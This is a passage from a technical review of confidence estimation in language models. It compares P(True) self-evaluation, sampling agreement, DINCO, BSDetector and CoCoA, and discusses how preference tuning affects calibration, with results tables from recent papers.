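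A model that reads the list can in principle overrule the majority, which a vote cannot do. But both methods have trouble when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. When that answer is being judged, the other four samples all repeat it in 66% of cases. The vote is then unanimous, and the list contains only five copies of the error. The repetition may even raise P(True). Larger samples don't solve the problem, because the wrong answer's share of the vote just approaches 90%.

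In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that recent models sometimes repeat a wrong answer when sampled again. They took one answer and three extra samples from each model for each of 99 TriviaQA questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra samples. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three.

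The share of agreeing samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. When Meyer and colleagues instead asked the models to state the probability that the answer was correct, the AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.959. They call this P(True), but it is a confidence that the model states in reply to a second prompt. With three extra samples, agreement can take only four values, which creates many ties and limits the AUROC. The small number of errors also makes all these AUROCs imprecise.

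### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

When the model strongly favors one answer, sampling may produce no alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), which has the model generate alternative answers deliberately. For short answers, DINCO uses beam search to look for several distinct answers with high likelihood. The model then judges each answer in a separate prompt, and DINCO divides the P(True) of the proposed answer by the total P(True) of all the answers.

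The method is meant to correct what Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim about an unfamiliar topic just because it appears in the prompt. A model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. If the model inflates its confidence in all such claims by about the same factor, dividing each confidence by the total removes that factor.

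Let P₀ be the P(True) of the proposed answer and Pᵢ that of rival i. The formula is

normalised P(True) = P₀ / max(1, P₀ + Σ Pᵢ × uᵢ × kᵢ).

The uniqueness weight uᵢ prevents the same rival from counting twice. If two rivals mean the same thing, each gets a weight of 1/2. The contradiction weight kᵢ is close to 1 for a rival that contradicts the proposed answer and close to 0 for a paraphrase of it. Both weights come from a small separate model trained to recognise when one statement implies or contradicts another.

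Here is a calculation with invented numbers for the birth year, where the proposed answer is 1980.

| Candidate | P(True) | Uniqueness weight | Contradiction weight | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (proposed) | 0.6 | – | – | 0.6 |
| 1990 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| the year 1990 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1985 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| the year 1980 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.6, so the normalised P(True) is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. If the rivals together had added only 0.1, the total would have been 0.7, and the formula would have divided by 1, leaving the score at 0.6. It doesn't raise the score when the total is below 1 because the list of rivals may not include the right answer.

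The full method averages this result with the vote share. If two of five samples say 1980, the final confidence is (0.375 + 0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.39. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because a model's most likely answer is often not the one with the highest P(True). For Qwen3-8B, they were the same answer on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

The next table shows their TriviaQA results for three instruction-tuned models. The vote share uses ten samples, while DINCO uses five samples and five rivals.

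| Score | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | Qwen3-1.7B: ECE | Qwen3-1.7B: AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.387 | 0.720 | 0.189 | 0.826 |
| Vote share | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.233 | 0.780 | 0.065 | 0.808 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.084 | 0.806 | 0.168 | 0.845 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.177 | 0.835 | 0.044 | 0.864 |

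For Qwen3-8B, normalisation reduced the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and the full method reduced it to 0.097. The AUROC also rose at each step in all three models. Normalisation can improve the ranking because the total it divides by varies between questions and tends to be higher when the model is wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding the vote share improved the ranking but more than doubled the ECE.

Normalisation depends heavily on the two weights. Without them, the normalised score for Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358, worse than the raw score's. In the birth-year example, dropping the weights would raise the total from 1.6 to 2.8, partly because "the year 1980" would count as a different answer from "1980". A correct answer with many paraphrases would then lose most of its confidence score.

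DINCO also did well on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For GPT-4.1, the ECE was 0.547 for raw P(True), 0.164 after normalisation and 0.089 for the full method. The AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.786, but the plain answer likelihood reached 0.800 without any samples or rivals. DINCO's main advantage over the likelihood for this model was therefore its calibration.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue against putting all the candidates in one prompt, because the model can then adjust its confidences to sum to 1. This hides the fact that it would accept several incompatible answers if it saw them separately. They found that joint prompting gave worse calibration, but in that test the model wrote several guesses with a confidence for each. With the 2022 list, the model judges only one answer, so it has no set of confidences to balance.

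Normalisation can't correct the score when a model is confident in a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer a P(True) of 0.95 and every rival about 0.01, the total stays below 1 and the score does not change. The method works best on questions where the model would give almost any plausible answer a high P(True).

### Combining self-evaluation with agreement

DINCO is one of several methods that combine self-evaluation with agreement among samples. An earlier one is BSDetector, from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. It uses a weighted average:

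confidence = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-reflection.

For the agreement score, the model answers the question five more times, reasoning step by step each time. The program compares each new answer with the original, using exact matching and a separate model that detects contradictions. For self-reflection, the model answers two follow-up questions about whether the original answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0. If agreement is 0.8 and the two replies are "Correct" and "I am not sure", which average 0.75, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785.

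The self-reflection score resembles P(True), but it is calculated from the model's written verdicts instead of token probabilities, so it works with closed models. With two questions, it can take only five values. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. CSQA tests common sense, and SVAMP contains school math problems.

| Score | GSM8k | CSQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, samples without reasoning | 0.660 | 0.583 | 0.671 | 0.689 |
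| Self-reflection alone | 0.831 | 0.506 | 0.839 | 0.655 |
| BSDetector, samples without reasoning | 0.837 | 0.665 | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| BSDetector | 0.951 | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.817 |

Combining agreement with self-reflection did better than either alone on every dataset. Chen and Mueller point out that self-reflection can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, which agreement alone would miss. But much of the improvement came from having the model reason before giving the extra answers. The table has no score for agreement alone on these better samples, so it is unclear how much self-reflection adds to the best version of agreement. The agreement score in the first row also lacks the exact matching that BSDetector uses.

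Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two measures of uncertainty:

uncertainty = uncertainty from token probabilities × average dissimilarity to the other samples.

The first factor in CoCoA can be the negative log-likelihood of the answer or a related measure. An answer with a likelihood of 0.57 has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.56, so if its average dissimilarity is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.56 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11. In tests on three base models, this product generally did better than the token-probability factor alone, and it did better than the sum of the two factors. If every sample repeats the same answer, the dissimilarity and the product are both close to 0 whatever the likelihood, so CoCoA can also miss repeated errors.

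CoCoA does not use P(True), although a later paper describes it as if it did. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) studied a voting scheme in which groups of samples can pass part of their vote to other groups with similar reasoning. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro 128 times each, and split each question's samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer, and the researchers tested which signals could predict whether that vote was right.

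| Signal | AUROC | Accuracy of the top quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group | 0.705 | 58.8 |
| P(True) combined with agreement | 0.649 | 54.9 |
| P(True), averaged over eight samples | 0.614 | 51.4 |
| P(True), raw | 0.472 | 32.1 |

The agreement signal is based on entropy and is highest when all eight samples choose the same option. Raw P(True) was slightly worse than guessing. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, below the overall rate of 35.4%.

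Agreement was a less useful score when multiplied by P(True). Suppose one group has an agreement of 0.9 and a P(True) of 0.3, while another has 0.5 and 0.8. Agreement ranks the first group higher, but the products are 0.27 and 0.40, which puts the second group first. Changing the order this way helps only if P(True) is usually right when the two measures disagree. Sakai and colleagues concluded that P(True) should not be part of the score in this setting. They blame the small model and the high sampling temperature of 1.5, which they think led the model to produce confident-sounding wrong answers and then accept them.

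A faulty reading of the token probabilities might also explain the result. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a widely used software library for measuring uncertainty. The score is the probability of the word "True", but the prompt has lettered options, so the model tends to reply with a letter. On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable token for Qwen3-14B was always a letter from A to D. In 129 cases it was C or D, which are options in the exam question but not possible verdicts.

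Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the faulty default score was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. Normalising "True" against "False" at the same position gave AUROCs of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. The token probabilities therefore contained the judgement, but the default score did not capture it. Guo and colleagues used larger Qwen3 models and did not rerun the delegation experiment, so they did not test whether this explains that experiment's AUROC of 0.472.

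### Cost in model calls

The table shows the number of calls needed to produce and score one answer, based on the sample sizes from the main experiments. A verdict counts as one call.

| Method | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic P(True) | 1 answer, 1 verdict | 2 |
| P(True) with comparison samples | 5 answers, 1 verdict | 6 |
| Vote share with five samples | 5 answers | 5 |
| Choice with "none of the above" | 4 answers, 1 choice | 5 |
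| Hybrid of Ren and colleagues | 4 answers, 1 choice, 1 verdict | 6 |
| DINCO | 5 samples, 5 rivals, a verdict on each candidate | 10, plus verdicts |
| BSDetector | 1 answer, 5 samples, 2 follow-up questions | 8 |
| CoCoA with M samples | 1 answer, M samples | M + 1 |
| Agreement in the delegation paper | 128 answers | 128 |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute. A P(True) verdict requires a single next-token prediction, whereas each follow-up question in BSDetector requires the model to write an explanation. Comparison samples also lengthen the verification prompt. The added length matters most for programs and worked solutions, where the samples help least.

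In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's measurements, DINCO needed 32% more computation than a vote with ten samples, and a version that generates and judges each rival answer in one step needed only 10% more. A vote with 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still did not match its calibration.

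## What does preference tuning do to P(True)?

The first good results for P(True) came from base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. In tuned models, P(True) usually still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but its values tend to be too high or too extreme. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from preference tuning, because most studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, which has been through several stages of training.

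### Early tests on tuned models

Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick test on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, from the same base models used in their other experiments. These models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, this temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and the order of the scores doesn't change. RLHF therefore seemed to have made the models overconfident while preserving the information in their probabilities.

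The researchers were not surprised by the miscalibration, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not correct. Their self-evaluation experiments all used base models, so the 2022 paper has no results on how well an RLHF model judges its own answers.

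*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested P(True) on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). The model did not return token probabilities, so they estimated P(True) by asking for the verdict repeatedly. They compared it with the share of ten sampled answers that had the most common meaning, which they used to estimate the answer likelihood. One of their three datasets, SciQ, contains science exam questions.

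| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True): ECE | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| P(True): ECE after temperature scaling | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.471 |
| P(True): Brier score after temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.309 | 0.476 |
| Answer likelihood: ECE | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Answer likelihood: ECE after temperature scaling | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

P(True) had the higher ECE on every dataset. Temperature scaling hardly changed it, probably because nearly all the scores were exactly 0 or 1, and temperature scaling has no effect on those values. The Brier scores almost equal the ECEs, which happens when nearly all scores are 0 or 1 because both measures then give the share of wrong verdicts. ChatGPT seems to have given the same verdict nearly every time it was asked about the same answer.

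The comparison slightly favors the answer likelihood, because it scored the most common of ten answers, whereas P(True) scored a single sampled answer, which is more likely to be wrong. The results also can't show what RLHF changed, because the researchers had no base version of ChatGPT to test. They did compare a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLHF, and found that the calibration of its answer probabilities generally got worse, but this comparison didn't include P(True).

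### Six models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests P(True) on the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models, using four-option questions from MMLU. Each model judged every option in turn, not just the one it would have chosen. The table shows the ECE. In the last two columns, the prompt used the chat template and presented the option as part of either the assistant's turn or the user's.

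| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, assistant's turn | Tuned, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Mean | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

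On plain text, the mean ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.27 for the tuned ones. In normal use, with the chat template and the answer in the assistant's turn, the tuned models' mean was 0.29. It changed little because the template improved calibration in three models and worsened it in the other three. Without Gemma 3 4B, the tuned models' mean falls to 0.21, with or without the template, and the base models' mean is 0.11.

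Three in four of the options are wrong, so a tendency to reply "True" leads to high calibration error in this test. A model that gave every option a P(True) of 1 would have an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B came close to this with the chat template. The same tendency adds less error when a model judges only its own choice. The tuned Gemma 3 4B chose the right option 58% of the time, so if it gave every answer it chose a P(True) of 1, its ECE would be 0.42.

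The low ECEs of some base models are weak evidence that the models can recognise a right answer. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Giving every option a P(True) of 0.25 would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875 without any knowledge of the subject.

Among the other base models, Llama 3.1 70B did far better than the constant, with a Brier score of 0.099, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse, at 0.193. Four of the six base models beat the constant. Of the tuned models in normal use, only Llama 3.1 70B beat it, narrowly, at 0.183. So tuning made P(True) worse even by a measure on which an uninformative constant earns no credit.

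The probabilities of the answer letters also became less reliable. When the models only had to choose an option, their mean ECE was 0.06 before tuning, 0.19 after it and 0.22 with the chat template. Accuracy, however, rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template.

### The same answer in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models are biased in favor of answers that appear to be their own. They tested this by putting the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asking the model whether it was correct. The table shows how much higher the mean P(True) and its ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn. "Open-ended" means the prompt showed a single answer without a list of options.

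| Models and questions | Rise in P(True), percentage points | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| Six open models, open-ended MMLU | 7.5 | 0.063 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 19.5 | 0.142 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 0.077 |

On MMLU, this ownership bias ranged from 7.0 points for Qwen3 30B to 31.2 for Gemma 3 4B. On the open-ended version, it was 0.6 points for Qwen3 30B, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, so it is not limited to open-weight models.

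Exactly one of the four options is correct, so their confidences should sum to 100%. The mean totals were about 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. So even in the user's turn, the models' total confidence in the options was too high. The lowest totals appear to be for P(True), since 198 and 135 differ by 63 points, or about four times 15.8.

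This bias is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, which would raise P(True) for the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer's appearance in their own turn as evidence that it is correct, as if they would have answered differently had it been wrong. This would explain why confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. For some wrong answers, it rose from near 0 in the user's turn to as much as 60% in the assistant's.

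On MMLU, the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, so the experiment measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, whether or not the model would have chosen it. It also can't show which stage of training creates the bias, because only the finished chat models judged answers in both turns.

Developers can use the bias to improve calibration by presenting a model's answer as the user's when they ask for a verdict. This lowered the mean ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 without any retraining, and both Llama models were then better calibrated than their base versions. But the mean Brier score was still 0.208, worse than 0.163 for the base models and 0.1875 for the constant.

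### Why rewards make verdicts extreme

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies, as the first section showed. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the replies it gives. Suppose that a model can't tell certain answers apart and that 70% of them are right. If it says "True" with probability p and earns 1 point for each correct verdict, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

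This is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to say "True" every time. If only 40% of the answers were right, it would be to say "False" every time. If a model learned this perfectly, its P(True) would jump from 0 to 1 where the chance of being right passes 50%.

DPO can have nearly the same effect. For each pair of replies, its loss is

−log σ(βΔ),

where Δ is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred reply over the other one, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. If "True" is the preferred verdict for 70% of these answers and "False" for the rest, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.7. This gives

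Δ = log(0.7 / 0.3) / β ≈ 0.85 / β.

With a β of 0.05, the log-odds of "True" would rise by about 17, which would take a P(True) of 0.5 to more than 0.9999999. Supervised fine-tuning on the same verdicts would settle at a P(True) of 0.7.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, go further and argue that DPO pushes the gap between preferred and rejected replies towards infinity, since a larger gap always lowers the loss for a given pair. Their argument assumes that the preferences never conflict. With the 70% and 30% split above, the gap has a finite limit, although at a small β that limit is too high to matter much in practice.

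### Three training methods on the same verdicts

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared these methods by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and makes the better ones more probable. The data included answers by the model and verdicts on whether they were correct. For DPO, β was 0.05.

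Only three of their seven tasks measured self-evaluation: GSM8K, TriviaQA, and a version of TriviaQA with retrieved documents. In these, the model answered, then replied "Yes" or "No" to "Is this answer correct?", and the score was the normalised probability of "Yes". The other four tasks used the probability of the answer's own label. Results for one type of score don't necessarily apply to the other. For GLM-4 9B, one of five chat models they tested without extra training, the ECE was below 0.09 on all four label tasks but between 0.137 and 0.315 on the self-evaluation tasks.

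The table shows the self-evaluation results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | With documents: ECE | With documents: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.069 | 0.773 | 0.255 | 0.829 | 0.158 | 0.863 |
| Supervised | 0.030 | 0.897 | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.066 | 0.924 |
| GRPO | 0.052 | 0.799 | 0.191 | 0.869 | 0.150 | 0.886 |
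| DPO | 0.047 | 0.629 | 0.172 | 0.851 | 0.123 | 0.850 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results throughout. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the paper's self-evaluation results mostly show otherwise. Both methods lowered the ECE on all three tasks, and GRPO also raised the AUROC on all three. DPO lowered the AUROC on GSM8K and on TriviaQA with documents.

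Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and excessive confidence. But on TriviaQA, the ECE fell substantially after both GRPO and DPO, although accuracy was 54.2% before the extra training, 54.4% after GRPO and 53.3% after DPO. The distribution of scores better explains the lower ECEs there. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers by P(True) into ten groups of equal size. Each cell in the next table gives a group's mean P(True), followed by its accuracy.

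| Group, from lowest to highest P(True) | None added | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.000, 17% | 0.119, 5% | 0.000, 14% | 0.000, 14% |
| 3rd | 0.234, 24% | 0.228, 15% | 0.000, 17% | 0.000, 18% |
| 4th | 0.977, 34% | 0.312, 23% | 0.000, 30% | 0.000, 27% |
| 5th | 1.000, 45% | 0.457, 44% | 0.011, 44% | 0.294, 42% |
| 6th | 1.000, 59% | 0.644, 64% | 0.959, 67% | 1.000, 62% |
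| 10th | 1.000, 94% | 0.938, 98% | 1.000, 96% | 1.000, 88% |

After GRPO, P(True) jumps from about 0 to nearly 1 between a group of answers with 44% accuracy and one with 67%. This is the switch at 50% predicted from the expected reward. Before GRPO, the jump came at too low an accuracy, and the model was almost certain of answers that were right only a third of the time. GRPO lowered the ECE by moving the jump to a higher accuracy, not by making the scores less extreme. It also made the model underconfident about some answers, such as those in the fifth group.

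Extreme scores give a developer little control over how cautious a system is. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever P(True) for the first answer fell below a cut-off. With the original model, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

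These runs compare training objectives, not ordinary tuning pipelines. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the extra training used verdicts that the researchers knew were correct. Ordinary preference data may contain few such verdicts, in which case nothing would move the jump towards 50%. The supervised run is best seen as a way to repair a finished chat model, and it requires questions with known answers.

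Chat models can also rank their answers well without such repair. On TriviaQA, the five models that Xie and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.748 and 0.859, well above the 0.472 that Sakai and colleagues found for Qwen3-1.7B. The same five were poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.181 to 0.411. Some of the apparent damage in tuned models may come from using the raw probability of "Yes" as the score. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the raw probability had an AUROC of only 0.520, but the normalised score reached 0.775.

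### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Reinforcement learning could also make models overconfident if the reward favors confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of better and worse replies. They added a random confidence score to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). These are the preferences of one reward model, ArmoRM.

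| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply or worse reply, no confidence scores | 2,737 | 231 |
| Better reply with high confidence or the same reply with low confidence | 2,884 | 89 |
| Worse reply with high confidence or the same reply with low confidence | 2,598 | 374 |
| Better reply with low confidence or worse reply with high confidence | 1,198 | 1,754 |

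When two replies differed only in their stated confidence, ArmoRM nearly always gave the high-confidence one a higher reward, even if the reply was bad. In the last comparison, adding random confidence scores raised how often it rewarded the worse reply more from 8% to 59%. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as rewards, had a weaker bias, giving the high-confidence version of identical replies a higher reward about 60% of the time.

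Leng and colleagues tested whether this bias affects chat models trained on such rewards. They retrained a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better replies, and the reverse on worse ones. They then trained chat models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, using either the original reward model or the retrained one. The retrained reward model produced a lower ECE than the original in all 24 combinations of two chat models, six datasets and two prompting styles. How a reward model scores confidence therefore affects how confident a chat model becomes.

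All these ECEs are for stated confidence, and Leng and colleagues did not measure P(True). Training with a reward model that favors confident wording might also make a model more likely to call its own answers true, but it could instead leave the probability of that one-word verdict unchanged.

Such biases may survive for a simpler reason. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers improve what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. Most benchmarks also score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which encourages models to guess.

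### Which stage of training is responsible?

To isolate the effect of preference tuning on P(True), researchers would have to measure P(True) on a model's own answers just before and after tuning. Existing studies of successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between training stages, measure something slightly different.

Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after preference tuning. They report that PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Compared with the supervised checkpoints, ordinary PPO raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in 11 of 24 cases and lowered it in 13. For Mistral-7B, DPO raised it in 6 of 12 cases. Higher accuracy explains some of the improvements. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 55% to 74%, and the ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

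Huang and colleagues scored each answer by its likelihood, calculated as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95 on 22,267 factual questions. Five base models made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors each, while their instruction-tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.018 for the base model and 0.262 for the instruction-tuned version.

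They also followed a series of Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated the probabilities on fewer tokens. Preference tuning then increased the gap in probability between the top token and the others, even when the top token was wrong. Both stages contributed to the overconfidence.

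A further experiment isolates DPO. Huang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes through the same preference data.

| Passes | Accuracy (%) | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 1,890 | 0.324 |
| 8 | 43.8 | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 2,137 | 0.410 |

This is good evidence that prolonged DPO can damage the calibration of the answer likelihood. But the researchers designed the experiment as a stress test, and DPO did not cause the same runaway growth in the top token's lead in Qwen3-8B.

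The prompt format also affects the number of confident errors. The next table counts these errors for base models with a few examples in the prompt, and for tuned models with either the same kind of plain prompt or the chat template.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

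Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase in errors, which is true if we compare the factors by which errors multiply. For Mistral-7B, errors rose 13.7-fold with the new weights and then roughly doubled with the template. If we count the added errors instead, the weights account for about half in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama-3-8B. For P(True), by contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template had little effect on average.

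The closest evidence on verdicts comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which measured the log-odds of one-word judgments about supplied texts. Six open-weight base models and their tuned versions judged whether statements were true and whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The study measured discrimination, not calibration, and the models did not judge their own answers.

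Tuning made judgments of authorship worse on average, and many models rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, two models with public checkpoints from every training stage, the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning.

Several base models were poor at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but their tuned versions did much better. A simple classifier that read the base models' internal activations could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the base models already had the information, and tuning improved how the models used it in their verdicts. However, *Truth in Contrast* found that training after pretraining consistently reduced the discrimination of P(True), so the effect seems to depend on the models and the statements.

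Laubrock also tested how strongly the models react to evidence. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by an AI. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds for "AI" would rise by log 16, or about 2.77. The log-odds of base models shifted by less than that, and those of most tuned models shifted by more. Such overreaction could produce extreme values of P(True) even when a model uses the right evidence.

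A small amount of supervised data can also reverse such judgments. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The added examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where it rated human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Two models with the same preference tuning could therefore give different verdicts because of a few thousand examples in an earlier stage of training.

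## Is P(True) more reliable than a confidence the model states?

Neither score is consistently better. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than its P(True), while the 2026 results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues favored P(True). Other comparisons from 2026 also had conflicting results. P(True) tends to be better calibrated than stated confidence in open-weight models that answer without reasoning first, and worse in models that reason. There are fewer results on discrimination, and they vary a lot between models.

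### The 2026 results side by side

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared the two scores on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from WikiTableQuestions and 836 harder table questions from TableBench. The TableBench questions involve calculation, fact checking and data analysis. The table below combines these results with figures from four papers introduced in earlier sections. The rows from Yang and colleagues are four of their 60 comparisons, all on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions.

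| Study | Model and task | Source of P(True) | ECE: stated | ECE: P(True) | AUROC: stated | AUROC: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Gemini 2.5 Flash, WikiTableQuestions | Not reported | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.812 | 0.507 |
| Voss | GPT-4o-mini, WikiTableQuestions | Not reported | 0.300 | 0.282 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Voss | Llama 3.3 70B, WikiTableQuestions | Not reported | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0.523 | 0.568 |
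| Voss | Gemini 2.5 Flash, TableBench | Not reported | 0.316 | 0.179 | 0.756 | 0.423 |
| Voss | GPT-4o-mini, TableBench | Not reported | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Voss | Llama 3.3 70B, TableBench | Not reported | 0.586 | 0.502 | 0.697 | 0.624 |
| Voss | DeepSeek-V3, TableBench | Not reported | 0.607 | 0.506 | 0.675 | 0.623 |
| Voss | GPT-4o, TableBench | Not reported | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
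| Matta and colleagues | Qwen 30B Thinking, SimpleQA | Token probabilities | 0.778 (RMSCE) | 0.700 (RMSCE) | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | Token probabilities | 0.573 | 0.256 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, thinking off, MMLU-Pro | Token probabilities | 0.181 | 0.113 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, thinking on, MMLU-Pro | Token probabilities | 0.105 | 0.131 | – | – |
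| Yang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort, MMLU-Pro | Token probabilities | 0.063 | 0.218 | – | – |
| *Not One Belief* | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Token probabilities | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.564 | 0.852 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, TriviaQA | Number the model writes | 0.029 | 0.133 | 0.956 | 0.920 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, TriviaQA | Number the model writes | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.937 | 0.959 |

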